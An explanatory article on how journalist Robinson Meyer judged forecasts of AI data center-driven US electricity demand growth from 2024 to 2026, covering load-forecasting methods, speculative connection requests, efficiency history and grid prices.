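# Robinson Meyer on forecasts of AI-driven growth in US electricity demand

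## The end of flat demand and what load forecasts measure

Robinson Meyer is a journalist who covers energy and climate change. Since 2024 he has several times discussed the forecast that data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) would end about two decades of nearly flat US electricity demand. He doubted it in 2024. In 2025 he accepted that demand was growing but thought speculative projects might be inflating the forecasts, and in November 2026 he looked back on his early doubts. How well those judgments hold up depends partly on what the forecasters predicted, and their headline numbers are easy to misread.

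Meyer joined The Atlantic in 2013 and was a staff writer covering energy when he left in December 2022 (Ahmed, *Atlantic staff writer Meyer departs*, 2022). He is the founding executive editor of Heatmap News, which covers decarbonization and the energy transition. He also contributes to the Opinion section of The New York Times, according to Climate One's profile *Robinson Meyer*. He hosts Heatmap's podcast, Shift Key, and in its early years co-hosted it with Jesse Jenkins, a professor of energy systems engineering at Princeton. In an April 2024 episode, they and Jonathan Koomey, who researches the energy use of computing, discussed whether AI would overwhelm the power system.

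### Two decades of flat demand

US electricity use once grew very fast. Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, put the average growth at 8.5% a year in the 1950s, when households were buying new appliances, and at 7.4% in the 1960s, when air conditioning spread. The rate then fell in every decade, to 2.4% in the 1990s, 0.8% in the 2000s and 0.2% in the 2010s. (The Meyer among those authors is Sophie Meyer of Grid Strategies, the power-sector consultancy that published the study. She is not the journalist.)

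Robinson Meyer gave a similar figure in July 2025, writing in *The Electricity Affordability Crisis Is Coming* that electricity use had grown by just 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2020. CSIS's *Strategic Perspectives on U.S. Electric Demand Growth* gives a higher figure of 0.5% a year for 2001 to 2024, because that period includes some growth before 2005 and after 2020.

The population and the economy kept growing while electricity demand stayed flat. Koomey's *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP* shows that electricity use tracked economic output almost exactly from the oil shocks of the 1970s until the mid-1990s, after which output grew faster. The usual explanation is efficiency. Canary Media mainly credits the replacement of incandescent bulbs, first by fluorescent bulbs and later by LEDs, with offsetting the demand that a growing population and economy would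 otherwise have added. The San Juan Daily Star also credits more efficient factories and refrigerators. Meyer also names cheap natural gas as a reason the power system stayed calm in the 2010s, though gas affects the supply and price of power more than how much of it people use.

For a decade, planners forecast demand growth of about 0.5% a year, and the industry built less. Wilson and Zimmerman (2023), in *The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over*, count an average of 1,700 miles of new high-voltage transmission lines a year in the first half of the 2010s and only 645 in the second half. A forecast of 2% or 3% annual growth would have been unremarkable in 1985, but it is a serious matter for an industry that has spent years building for almost no growth.

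### Peak demand, electricity use and load factor

Load is the electricity that customers draw from the grid. Forecasters measure its growth in two ways, which can give quite different results.

Peak demand is the highest load in a period, measured in gigawatts (GW). It determines how many power plants and lines a region needs, because the grid has to meet demand even in the highest hour. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had a record peak of more than 85 GW in the summer of 2023. Electricity use is the total energy that customers consume over a period, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). An air conditioner that runs only on hot afternoons adds a good deal to the summer peak but little to the year's total, while a data center that runs day and night adds heavily to both.

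Load factor, which is average load divided by peak load, connects the two measures. According to the 2025 Grid Strategies study, planners expected the country to use 4,335 TWh in 2025, or an average load of about 495 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. The summer peak was 829 GW, so the load factor was about 60%. By 2030, they expected annual use to grow by 1,394 TWh, an average of 159 GW, and peak load to grow by 166 GW. The new demand alone therefore has a load factor of 96%.

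That is very high. Dominion, which serves northern Virginia's cluster of data centers, reported 82% for its large data centers in 2024. Growth outside the peak hours explains part of the gap; electric heating in New York, for example, raises winter use but not the summer peak. Wilson and colleagues also suspect that some forecasters assume large customers will run at close to full power all year, which they call unrealistic. A single set of forecasts has peak demand growing 3.7% a year and electricity use growing 5.7% a year, so a forecast of one can't be checked directly against a measurement of the other.

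### How a utility makes a load forecast

The older method is statistical. A utility divides its customers into classes, such as homes, shops and offices, and industry. It uses past records to estimate how each class's electricity use changes with the number of customers, the state of the local economy and the weather. It then applies projections of population and economic growth, subtracts the expected savings from efficiency programs and rooftop solar panels, and calculates peak demand in a year of average weather. The method suits small customers because there are so many of them that errors about individual customers tend to cancel out.

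That logic fails for large loads, meaning customers big enough for the utility to forecast individually. Georgia Power told its regulator in 2023 that some single projects exceeded 1 gigawatt (GW), compared with a forecast peak of about 17 GW for its whole area. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) also points out that there is little history to fit a curve to, because many of these facilities are of new types and the technology inside them changes quickly.

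So utilities now run the statistical forecast for ordinary customers and add the large loads they know about, chiefly from connection requests, in which developers ask for power at a planned site. For each project, the forecaster has to estimate whether it will be built, how much of the requested power it will use, when it will open and how fast its demand will grow after that. That growth alone can take years. Dominion connected 75 data centers between 2019 and 2023 with an eventual capacity of 3 GW, and expected them to need another three to five years to reach it.

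Much of this depends on judgment, and utilities judge differently. Duke Energy, in the Carolinas, cut each large project in its 2023 forecast by 30% to 60%, so a request for 1,000 megawatts would have entered the forecast as 400 to 700 megawatts. Georgia Power appears to have counted about half of the 25.8 GW in its project pipeline for 2029, according to *Strategic Industries Surging* (Wilson, Zimmerman and Gramlich, 2024). A Texas law led ERCOT to count projects that had no signed contract if the transmission company vouched for them in an "officer letter". ERCOT then included half of that load in its planning forecast. Its forecast peak for 2029 rose from the 88 GW it had filed with the federal regulator to about 125 GW, by the Grid Strategies estimate. A different discount would have changed that figure by many gigawatts, even if customers' requests had stayed the same.

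A region can also have several defensible forecasts for the same year because forecasts serve different purposes. MISO, the grid operator for a band of states from Minnesota to Louisiana, uses one forecast for reliability, which assumes average weather and includes only committed customers, and another for long-term planning, which adds projections and trends. Georgia Power designs its forecast to have a 95% chance of being too high because it is guarding against a shortage, but its customers may have to pay for plants that turn out to be unnecessary.

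### Adding the forecasts up

Each planning area, which may be one utility or a whole grid operator's territory, files its own demand forecasts with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission on Form 714. No federal agency publishes a national total of these forecasts, but Grid Strategies has added up the filings every year since 2023.

The consultancy's staff have to clean the filings first. The regulator does not appear to check the load forecasts, and some planning areas report in the wrong units. Some areas also lie inside others, so the staff have to decide which filings to leave out to avoid counting the same customers twice. They then add up the summer peaks forecast for five years ahead and subtract the current ones. They use summer because the national peak is higher then than in winter. The regions do not all peak in the same hour, so the sum is best read as an index of how much capacity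 the planners together think they need.

The December 2023 report forecast that demand would grow by 38 GW by 2028. The five-year growth forecast was 4.7%, up from 2.6% a year earlier. New factories and data centers both contributed to the increase, and ten planning areas accounted for all of the upward revision. Wilson and Zimmerman thought the total was probably too low, because planners had made many of the filed forecasts in late 2022 or early 2023 and several utilities had since raised theirs.

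The next report, in December 2024, gave two totals because of this lag, and both circulate. The official filings added up to 66 GW of growth by 2029. Four areas had published newer numbers since filing, and Grid Strategies estimated that these would add about 37 GW in Texas, 15 GW in the territory of the mid-Atlantic grid operator PJM, 7 GW at Georgia Power and 2 GW in the Pacific Northwest, bringing the total to 128 GW. The smaller total is the better comparison with the 38 GW of 2023. The larger was more current, but none of the four updates was final. The 2025 filings exceeded the updated figures in Texas and PJM, but Georgia Power filed a peak of 25.8 GW for 2030, below the 29.7 GW that Grid Strategies had estimated for 2029.

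In November 2025 the total reached 166 GW by 2030. This total, too, includes an update of about 16 GW for SPP, the grid operator of the central plains. Without that update, the filings add up to about 150 GW.

| Grid Strategies report | Period | Growth in summer peak | Over five years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 2023–2028 | 38 GW | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| December 2024, as filed | 2024–2029 | 66 GW | 8.2% | 1.6% |
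| December 2024, with updates | 2024–2029 | 128 GW | 15.8% | 3.0% |
| November 2025, as filed | 2025–2030 | about 150 GW | 18% | 3.4% |
| November 2025, with update | 2025–2030 | 166 GW | 20% | 3.7% |

The last two columns are often a source of confusion. The 2023 report led with 4.7%, which is growth in peak demand over five years, while the 2025 report led with 3.7%, which is growth per year, so the forecast can appear to have fallen. The annual rate comes from the fifth root of the five-year growth factor. For the 2023 report, that factor is 1.047 and its fifth root is about 1.009, or 0.9% a year. For the 2025 report, the factor is 995 GW divided by 829 GW, or 1.20, and its fifth root is 1.037, or 3.7% a year. The forecast annual growth rate therefore rose about fourfold in two years.

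Data centers account for roughly 90 GW of the 166 GW, manufacturing for 30 GW, oil, gas and mining for about 10 GW, and everything else, including electric vehicles and heating, for about 30 GW. These figures are rounded and add up to slightly less than the total. The split is Grid Strategies' own interpretation of utility documents, some of which give little detail. According to Wilson and colleagues, no public utility forecast separates AI from other data center load, so the 90 GW includes ordinary cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining. "AI-driven growth" is therefore an inference from these totals, though a reasonable one for much of the increase.

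Texas alone accounts for about a third of the growth, so the national figure is sensitive to how the state's grid operator, ERCOT, treats its list of projects. The Texas forecast has also kept climbing. ERCOT told state lawmakers that demand would reach about 175 GW by 2032, nearly double the record set in July 2026, according to Axios' *The grid's climate stress test* (2026).

The totals show how quickly and how much planners changed their forecasts, but not whether anyone will build the data centers or whether the grid could serve them all on time. Grid Strategies itself thought the data center part of the 2025 total was about 25 GW too high. Forecasts can also be too low. In 2022 planners expected the summer peak to grow by 18 GW over the following three years, but by 2025 they put that growth at 25 GW. Wilson and colleagues call the later figure actual growth, though it is based on the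 planners' forecast for the summer of 2025 rather than a metered peak.

When Meyer and Jenkins interviewed Koomey in April 2024, Grid Strategies' national forecast was for 38 GW of growth, or 0.9% a year. The 128 GW and 166 GW figures came later.

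## The argument from history: Meyer's doubts in 2024

Meyer stated his early doubts most fully in a Heatmap article from the spring of 2024, which he built around a failed forecast from 1999. The article, *Is AI Really About to Devour All Our Energy?*, has the subtitle "There is precedent for this panic," according to getAbstract's summary of the same title.

A rush to build gas plants prompted the article. thinc.blog's *Electricity Demand will Rise, But How Much?* (2024) reprinted passages in which Meyer reported that utilities in at least six Southern states had won or were seeking permission to fast-track more than 10 GW of gas plants. Duke Energy alone wanted 9 GW, triple its previous request. The utilities cited load growth, but Meyer thought it almost impossible to tell how much of that growth came from AI. Utilities did not separate data centers from factories, or AI from bitcoin mining,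 and several might be counting the same project. Wonkette's *Will AI Eated All The Electricity And Are We DOOMED?* quotes his conclusion that "there is surprisingly little evidence that AI, specifically, is driving surging electricity demand."

Meyer did not deny that demand was growing, and he allowed that AI might use much more energy in the future. He objected mainly to the remedy, since utilities could instead install batteries, build power lines or pay some customers to use less during cold snaps and other peaks. The danger, he wrote, was that "we'll build too much of the wrong kind" of power.

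Koomey supplied much of the technical case. He told Meyer that many estimates assumed Nvidia's AI chips drew their full rated power, when they probably drew about half, because chipmakers leave a safety margin. He also rejected a Morgan Stanley analysis in which US data center electricity use could triple within a year. He said there weren't enough builders, generators or transformers, and some equipment had a 24-month backlog. This is a good argument against tripling in a year, but it doesn't limit how far demand could eventually rise. The backlog also suggests strong demand for the equipment. Koomey did expect AI to cause problems in some places, such as Ireland and Loudoun County, Virginia.

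Meyer made his case at length in April 2024 on the Shift Key episode *A Skeptic's Take on AI and Energy Growth*, where he and Jenkins asked whether the alarm was "a sales pitch meant to build more gas plants". In Heatmap's *How AI Ate the American Economy* (2026), Meyer recalled coming away with "lots of very rational reasons to be skeptical" about AI as a major new source of demand.

The argument is that present forecasts deserve doubt for two reasons. First, people wrongly predicted in 1999 that computing would overwhelm the grid. Computing did grow enormously, but efficiency absorbed most of the growth. Second, utilities now benefit from similar predictions, which help them win approval for gas plants. Neither Meyer nor Koomey put the argument quite so bluntly, and its steps are not equally strong.

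### The forecast of 1999

On May 31, 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal, the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. They thought it reasonable to project that half of the electric grid would power the "digital-Internet economy" within ten years.

They got there by estimating how much electricity computing already used and extrapolating. According to Wonkette, their estimate included home computers and their peripherals, the internet itself and the factories that made the devices. It came to about 13% of US electricity. Major investment banks also extrapolated from a share of that size to half the grid's electricity, according to getAbstract.

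Huber and Mills's starting figure of 13% was about four times too high. Koomey, then a scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues added up the electricity that the equipment actually used. In Latitude Media's *A skeptic's take on AI electricity load growth*, a 2025 podcast interview, he gave their result as 3% for all computing. Meyer's article made the error look larger because it compared the 13% with an estimate of less than 1% for the internet alone.

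A mistake that large in the starting figure makes an extravagant forecast look attainable. Computing's share would have to grow by about 14% a year to go from 13% to 50% in ten years, but by about 32% a year if it started at 3%. At 14% a year, a 3% share would have grown to less than 12% over the decade.

Even that did not happen. Koomey told Latitude Media that data centers doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, but from about half a percent of all electricity, and that they had reached only about 1% by around 2010. In 2024 Meyer put computers at 1% to 4% of US power demand, "depending on which estimate you trust", and called that about the same share as in the late 1990s. The range is too wide to support the comparison, since the share could have quadrupled and still fallen within it. Koomey's former laboratory later estimated that data centers alone had used 4.4% in 2023.

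Meyer also pointed out that the forecast had been "extremely convenient" for Mills, a scientific adviser to the Greening Earth Society. The fossil fuel industry funded that group, which argued that carbon dioxide pollution would improve the environment. A month after the Shift Key episode, Mills testified to a Senate committee about the growth of electricity demand (*Testimony of Mark P. Mills*, 2024).

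The 1999 episode is good evidence that banks and other serious institutions can adopt a bad number about computing, and the risk remains. The International Energy Agency's January 2024 estimate of data centers' worldwide electricity use in 2022 was 50% higher than its later estimate for the same year, published by October.

But the precedent is weaker evidence about the forecasts Meyer doubted, which were far more modest. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, thought data centers could use more than 9% of US generation by 2030, a little over double its estimate of their existing share. The fact that computing did not take half the grid is little evidence that it won't take a tenth. Planners were also working from connection requests, whereas Huber and Mills had projected a national share. The 1999 forecast is also a biased example, since people remember it because it failed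 so badly.

### How efficiency absorbed the growth

The stronger part of the historical argument explains why the alarm was false. Electricity use for computing equals the amount of computing multiplied by the electricity each unit takes. If the electricity per unit falls as fast as the amount of computing rises, total use stays flat.

The Shift Key episode's reading list includes Koomey's work on data centers' electricity use worldwide. Researchers in this field usually work from the bottom up, estimating how many servers, storage drives and network devices data centers have installed, multiplying by the typical power draw of each, and adding the electricity used for cooling and lost in power delivery. Much of the equipment data comes from market research firms such as IDC and Gartner, and it can take two or three years to become usable.

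Koomey, Eric Masanet and three others published a 2020 paper in *Science* on global data center energy use, which is listed in Koomey Analytics' *What We Do*. As Koomey summarized the main result for Latitude Media, data centers' computing output rose about sixfold from 2010 to 2018 while their electricity use rose by 6%. Electricity per unit of computing therefore fell by about 82%, or nearly 20% a year.

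Several changes produced that fall. Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors, which cut the energy needed for each operation. For decades they could also lower a chip's voltage as the transistors shrank. When that stopped working in the early 2000s, they put several processing cores on one chip and ran calculations in parallel. Companies meanwhile moved their computing from small corporate data centers, where servers often sat underused, to "hyperscale" centers, the very large facilities run by the biggest technology companies. These centers keep their servers busier, so they need fewer for the same work, and they waste less electricity on cooling and power delivery.

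The outcome depended heavily on how fast computing grew. When electricity per unit of computing falls by 20% a year, computing can grow by 25% a year without raising electricity use, which is almost exactly the rate of sixfold growth in eight years. If computing doubled every year and efficiency improved no faster than before, electricity use would rise by about 60% a year.

AI could upset the balance, either because efficiency gains slow or because demand for computing grows faster. Shayle Kann, the investor who interviewed Koomey for Latitude Media, pointed out that the industry has already moved to hyperscale centers and can't repeat that gain. In 2017, companies began filling data centers with power-hungry equipment designed for AI, according to a 2025 MIT Technology Review article excerpted by the forum user coyotino. Meyer noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips would use 25 times less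 energy than the previous generation for the same computation, but that saves electricity only if customers want less than 25 times as much computation.

Many in the industry think they will want far more. The usual argument is the Jevons paradox, the idea that making something cheaper to use can raise total consumption of it. Koomey was unconvinced. He said that people drive a bit more when cars become more efficient, but that such effects typically cancel only 10% to 20% of the saving. For the paradox to hold, they would have to cancel more than 100%. He thought the industry was assuming close to infinite demand for AI, and he doubted that customers would pay enough to justify the investment. He also saw plenty of room for savings in specialized chips, software and algorithms. Kann replied that demand only had to exceed what companies could build over the next few years, not be infinite.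 He thought it would, given the hundreds of billions of dollars already planned for data centers.

Koomey's reading of the history allows for a boom. Data centers' electricity use doubled in five years before the industry turned seriously to efficiency. When Kann asked whether AI would also see a spike and then a long period of slow growth, Koomey called that a reasonable way to think about it. But a utility forecasting five years ahead could be right about the spike even if slow growth followed. Koomey also said that nobody could predict computing's electricity use more than a few years out. The efficiency argument is therefore stronger against a forecast for 2035 than against one for 2028, and the forecasts utilities used to justify gas plants in 2024 were mostly near-term.

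### The charge against the utilities

Regulated utilities have a reason to like high forecasts. They generally earn a return on what they invest, so, as the campaign group Evergreen Action puts it, the more they invest, the more they profit. Gas plants are also attractive to them because, as Inside Climate News' *Riding the High From Data Centers* explains, utilities in most states recover the cost of building a plant through regulated rates and pass the changing cost of fuel on to customers, who pay more if gas becomes expensive.

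Koomey made the accusation directly in *If you think new electricity load growth is a crisis, think again*, writing that there were many reasons to believe utilities were "fanning the crisis mentality" out of self-interest, with data that were "at best incomplete". Meyer was more careful. On the podcast he raised the sales pitch as a question, and in the article he stressed that utilities compete for the same customers and keep those customers' names secret, which can inflate forecasts even if everyone is sincere. According to Wonkette, he also observed that AI was new enough to be a convenient argument for companies that already wanted to burn more gas.

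A motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that anyone did, so evidence from people with different interests is more useful. That evidence was mixed. Microsoft, which had three data center campuses in Georgia Power's territory, told the state regulator in 2024 that the utility risked over-forecasting load through 2030 and buying too much carbon-intensive power. In the same filing, Microsoft agreed that most of the data center growth was real and that Georgia Power needed more capacity. Ric O'Connell of GridLab, a nonprofit that advises on changes to the grid, told S&P Global in March 2024 that "maybe some of this gas is needed", though he thought the Southeastern utilities wanted far too much. Meyer noticed that the alarm had spread beyond the companies that stood to gain. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, was also warning about AI's electricity use, and he saw this as a difference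 from 1999.

Some later gas projects are harder to dismiss as a pitch. S&P Global reported in 2026 that Entergy planned to spend $12.9 billion on 5.2 GW of gas plants in Louisiana to serve a single data center campus, Meta's Hyperion. The plan still needed state approval, and it doesn't show that gas was the best way to supply the campus. But Entergy has a named customer with a supply agreement, which Meyer found missing from the 2024 plans.

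Doubting a forecast is also risky, because planners who forecast too little demand raise the risk of blackouts, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential* (2026) points out. Meyer's alternatives to gas partly addressed this risk, since batteries and flexible customers would also help with a real increase in peak demand.

### Lovins's version in 2025

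A year later Amory Lovins, a physicist known for decades of work on energy efficiency, made the same argument more strongly. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) described the 1999 forecast as a coal industry claim that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020, a later date than Forbes gave. He added that the forecast led companies to build hundreds of power plants that nobody needed, and that investors lost money. He feared that a new "electricity bubble" would waste hundreds of billions of dollars.

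Lovins accepted that demand was growing quickly in hotspots such as Northern Virginia, but he thought forecasters were wrongly extrapolating from them to the whole country. He thought data centers could plausibly account for about a quarter of US electricity growth over the rest of the decade, while many projections put their share at half to three-quarters. He said the AI boom gave officials a pretext to favor gas, coal and nuclear plants that could not compete with solar, wind and storage. He proposed making data center developers guarantee their power payments, backed by bonds or insurance, so that other customers would not pay for a bad forecast. That proposal makes sense whether or not the forecasts are right.

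His confidence that AI would stay small has held up less well. Lovins estimated that AI accounted for about 3.3 GW of the 41 GW that the world's data centers drew on average in 2023, and that its technical efficiency was quadrupling roughly every year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI computing was using tens of gigawatts worldwide by mid-2026. The two estimates may not cover the same equipment, but even 20 GW would be a sixfold increase in about three years. Efficiency had not kept up with demand, at least in the short run. But AI still accounted for only a few percent of US electricity use, less than air conditioning or lighting.

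## Speculative projects in utility forecasts: Meyer's judgment in 2025

By July 2025 Meyer no longer doubted that demand was rising. In *The Electricity Affordability Crisis Is Coming*, he called this "now widely understood" and cited a projection from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) that electricity use would grow by 1.7% a year over the next few years. He had worried in 2024 that utilities would build too many gas plants, but now he worried that the country could not add supply fast enough and that prices would jump. He also set out a "bear case" in which the price increases never came, based largely on the possibility that some of the forecast demand was not real.

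Meyer accepted the EIA's figure of 1.7% growth a year, which was far below what planners were forecasting. At that rate, US electricity use would rise by about 380 TWh in five years, compared with 1,394 TWh in the planners' forecasts that November. The two don't strictly conflict, because the EIA was looking only a few years ahead. Still, Meyer thought the utilities' forecasts might be much too high.

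### How a request turns into forecast demand

Meyer got the central idea from Peter Freed, Meta's director of energy strategy from 2014 to 2024, who now advises investors and companies on data centers and clean energy. In Heatmap's *What's Really Holding Back New Data Centers* (2025), a March episode of Shift Key, Freed described speculation "the likes of which the industry has never seen". A year later, Meyer recalled Freed's phrase for the speculators, "two guys in a pickup truck", who would announce that they were data center developers and have their project counted in the forecasts.

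In Meyer's account, a speculative developer secures a site and requests power before it has a tenant. A company with a real project may also apply to several utilities at once, let them bid against each other and choose a site late in the process. Each utility expects new demand and raises its forecast. It then plans power plants and lines, and asks regulators to let it raise rates to pay for them. Eventually the developers build in one place or give up, and some of the expected demand never appears.

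This can happen even when every utility is cautious. Suppose a developer plans one 1 GW data center and asks each of four utilities to supply it. Each utility knows that many projects fail, so it counts only half of the request. Together, the four forecasts include 2 GW, although the developer will build at most 1 GW. A 50% discount would be right on average if each request had an even chance of success, but only one of the four can succeed. If the developer is equally likely to choose any of the utilities, each should count no more than 250 MW, or 125 MW if there is also an even chance that the developer builds nothing.

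A utility can't easily work this out because it can't see the other three requests. Freed and Allison Clements, a former member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, explained why in a 2025 article for Utility Dive. Utilities usually have no formal queue for large customers, or at least no transparent one. Applying takes little time or money, and a project can move up the list because the state wants the jobs. Meyer wrote that in some places the queue was "little more than an Excel file".

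Multiple requests don't always mean speculation, though. Freed and Clements pointed out that companies have long studied a handful of sites at once to make sure that at least one works, and that they often return to the rejected sites for later projects. A duplicate request can therefore be wrong as a forecast for 2028 but roughly right for 2032. Freed and Clements thought the number of half-formed projects with no customer was new.

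The number of speculative projects is hard to establish because load requests are not subject to the transparency rules that apply to power plants. Latitude Media's *Phantom data centers are flooding the load queue* reported guesses by industry insiders that some developers were making dozens of requests at once. Much of the published testimony also originates with Freed. That article quotes him, and he had told Latitude Media in December 2024 that he had seen nothing like it in 15 years around the business. PNNL, a US national laboratory, also describes the lack of a standard way to manage these queues, but one of the two works it cites for this is the article by Freed and Clements. Freed was well placed to know, but reports that repeat him are not independent evidence.

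### What the forecasts look like without the speculation

Freed told Meyer and Jenkins that data centers would probably add between 30 and 100 GW of load by 2030, and that he would bet on more than 50 GW. Data centers drawing 50 GW around the clock would use about a tenth of the country's electricity. But the projections he looked at from utilities with a lot of data center demand added up to far more than that.

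Meyer suggested watching what the big technology companies planned to spend, which is better evidence than connection requests because requests cost little to file. Meta's planned capital spending rose from $38 billion in 2024 to $65 billion in 2025, and Microsoft and Google each planned to spend about $80 billion. He said Meta's spending was especially informative because the company has no cloud business and builds only for itself. By February 2026, he put that year's investment in data centers at $600 billion to $700 billion.

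In November 2025, Grid Strategies compared utilities' forecast of 90 GW of new data center load by 2030 with the roughly 65 GW that independent analysts expected, according to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*. The forecasts probably differed because companies were reserving several sites while planning to build on one, as in Meyer's bear case.

Removing the 25 GW gap lowers forecast growth in national peak demand over five years from 166 GW to 141 GW, or from 3.7% a year to 3.2%. The gap is large, but removing it changes the forecast less than one might expect from talk of phantom data centers.

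Projected electricity use falls further with a more realistic load factor than the forecasts' 96%. John Wilson of Grid Strategies noted that even AI data centers have to stop for maintenance. If the remaining 141 GW ran at 82%, as Dominion's large data centers do, it would use about 1,010 TWh a year instead of 1,394 TWh, and national electricity use would still grow by about 4.3% a year. This calculation is rough because it applies a figure for data centers to all new load, but the result is well above the 1.7% growth that Meyer cited.

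| Forecast for 2025–2030 | Growth in peak demand | Growth in electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Planners' forecasts | 166 GW (3.7% a year) | 1,394 TWh (5.7% a year) |
| With 25 GW less data center load | 141 GW (3.2% a year) | not estimated separately |
| With 25 GW less and an 82% load factor | 141 GW (3.2% a year) | about 1,010 TWh (4.3% a year) |

The lists of proposed projects are much more inflated than the forecasts. At expert roundtables summarized in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Drivers of Electricity Prices and Load Growth in the United States*, participants said that Texas alone had more than 200 GW of load in its queue and another 130 GW of speculative interest that nobody had formally processed. That is more than the growth planners forecast for the whole country, so they must already be leaving most of it out.

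Aurora Energy Research, which tracks projects nationally, counted 277 GW of proposed data centers that had at least a connection filing, a permit or control of a site. Keel Infra, a vendor whose newsletter reported the count, noted that 145 GW of this, more than half, came from developers with no data centers in operation. Another 51 GW came from companies whose plans were 10 to 500 times the size of what they already ran. The remaining 81 GW or so came from more established developers. An inexperienced developer can still succeed, particularly with an experienced partner.

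Georgia Power's list shows the same problem at a single utility. In 2024 its ten-year pipeline of large projects grew by more than 12,000 megawatts to 36,500, according to Heatmap's *Georgia Just Released Eye-Popping New Energy Demand Estimates*. Projects due in 2028 and 2029 more than tripled, from 6,000 to 19,990 megawatts. Data centers under construction accounted for about 3,330 megawatts and those awaiting construction for just over 4,100, together a fifth of the list. Judging the list by that share is a little unfair to the utility, since nobody would have started building in 2024 for a connection in 2033. But Georgia Power told its regulator that the update "should provide further certainty" that its forecast was materializing, and a longer list of requests is poor evidence of that compared with actual construction.

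Utilities reply that their forecasts rest on signed commitments rather than everything in the pipeline. That is true of some forecasts, such as MISO's reliability forecast, but not of ERCOT's. The size of the commitment also matters, because a customer can easily abandon an application fee of a few thousand dollars. Freed and Clements proposed fees that rise as a project advances, perhaps into the millions, along with proof that the developer can build such a project or has paid a deposit on equipment. According to the roundtable participants, demand forecasts fell considerably where utilities required financial security. PJM's January 2026 forecast was also lower than its previous one, at least for the near term.

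Some speculative projects were collapsing by February 2026, when Freed returned to Shift Key. In the transcript Heatmap published, he said that projects from inexperienced developers were getting stuck in permitting, running into local opposition or failing to raise money, though he still got calls from people who wanted to turn a refrigerated warehouse into a data center. He said that maybe 10% of proposed projects would end up as fully built campuses. That is a share of projects, not of gigawatts, and a half-built campus still uses power, so it doesn't contradict his earlier estimate of 50 GW or more.

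Freed described another reason grid forecasts could be too high, which Meyer's bear case had not included. Many developers were building their own gas plants on site, usually as a stopgap until they could connect to the grid. These data centers are real and use a lot of electricity, but they add little or nothing to the load a utility has to serve until they connect.

Other forecasters were meanwhile raising their numbers. Heatmap's *Data Centers Will Use Enough Electricity to Power Every U.S. Household* reported that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, had raised its forecast of US data center demand in 2035 from 106 GW to 194 GW between one outlook and the next. This is still a forecast, and it extends five years beyond the utilities' figures. But BloombergNEF has no power plants to justify to a regulator, so the self-interest that Meyer and Koomey suspected in 2024 doesn't explain the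 increase.

### Why Meyer still expected growth

Meyer did not think speculation could account for all the new demand. He wrote that data centers were its largest source but "not the majority of it". The rest came from new factories, electric vehicles and new homes. Later that month on Shift Key, in Heatmap's *Why We’re Worried About Electricity Prices* (2025), he put data centers at perhaps 30% to 40% of the coming growth. He also thought households had already made most of the easy savings from LED bulbs and similar upgrades, so efficiency would no longer offset new demand as it had in the 2010s.

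The Grid Strategies figures, published four months later, only partly support Meyer. Data centers account for roughly 55% of the growth in peak demand, a majority. But if the independent analysts are right about 65 GW and the rest of the forecast is sound, that drops to 46%, still the largest share but not a majority. Meyer's statement in the article may therefore be correct for the reason he gave in the bear case, though his figure of 30% to 40% looks too low either way.

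His larger point is better supported. Even if no new data centers opened, the remaining 76 GW would raise peak demand by about 1.8% a year, twice the rate that planners in 2023 had forecast for all customers. Some of that load is uncertain too, since factory owners also shop around among utilities and forecasts for electric vehicles depend on policy.

To eliminate the growth altogether, Meyer had to add more assumptions. The 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have to severely weaken the electric vehicle market, so that companies canceled car and battery factories and fewer people bought the cars. There would also have to be a mild recession. On the podcast, the hosts agreed that this was an aggressive scenario that depended on many assumptions. They also noted that the assumptions were linked, because a collapse in AI investment would itself weaken the economy. That makes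 the scenario more likely than if its parts were independent. It would still require a serious downturn, and Jenkins thought people should expect higher electricity prices unless the economy collapsed.

Meyer also acknowledged that the data centers that did get built might end up using less power. By February 2026 he was less hopeful. He recalled that two years earlier Nvidia had been promising chips that used around 90% less electricity, and said those chips were now spreading but load was still growing. Freed took this as confirmation of the Jevons paradox, which Koomey had doubted. It doesn't quite confirm the paradox, since AI use may have grown mainly because the models improved and companies spent heavily on them, not because computing became cheaper. The distinction hardly matters to a utility, because efficiency had not reduced total demand in either case.

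### Supply and prices

Meyer's main argument was about supply. Manufacturers had already sold nearly all their large gas turbines through the end of the decade. North America's capacity to export liquefied natural gas was due to double between 2024 and 2028, which would leave power plants competing with foreign buyers for fuel. Tariffs had raised the cost of the copper and steel used in the grid. Congress had cut the tax credits for wind and solar, and the Energy Department had just canceled a $4.9 billion loan guarantee for the Grain Belt Express, a 5 GW transmission line from the Great Plains to the Midwest. Any one of these problems might have been manageable, but Meyer thought that together they made a price spike likely.

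Meyer could doubt the forecasts and still worry about a shortage, because even modest growth in demand is a problem if supply can barely grow.

The turbine shortage was less of a barrier than he expected, at least for developers in a hurry. Freed said in 2026 that these developers were using many kinds of smaller engines and turbines, and Meyer acknowledged that Elon Musk's xAI had shown that turbines were available to anyone who didn't care about the pollution. Freed was hearing more about shortages of electricians, transformers and circuit breakers. These shortages slow data centers as well as power plants, so they limit both demand and supply.

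Speculative demand can also raise prices even if it never materializes. PJM pays power plants to be available when it needs them. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve margin, typically around 15% in summer, and buys that much capacity in an auction. Jenkins said on the podcast that the price had been about $20 to $30 per megawatt per day when the region had plenty of plants. It rose to more than $200 in 2024 and hit a cap of $329 in July 2025. Without the cap, which Pennsylvania's governor had won in a legal settlement, customers could have paid another $8.3 billion.

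The forecast determines how much PJM buys, so a data center that has only been proposed can push up the price if the forecast includes it. The research firm Rhodium Group says proposed data centers are indirectly responsible for price increases in the region. Jenkins put more of the blame on PJM's slow process for connecting new power plants, which can take three to five years and keeps developers from responding to high prices. Both explanations can be true, since prices jump when demand rises and supply can't follow.

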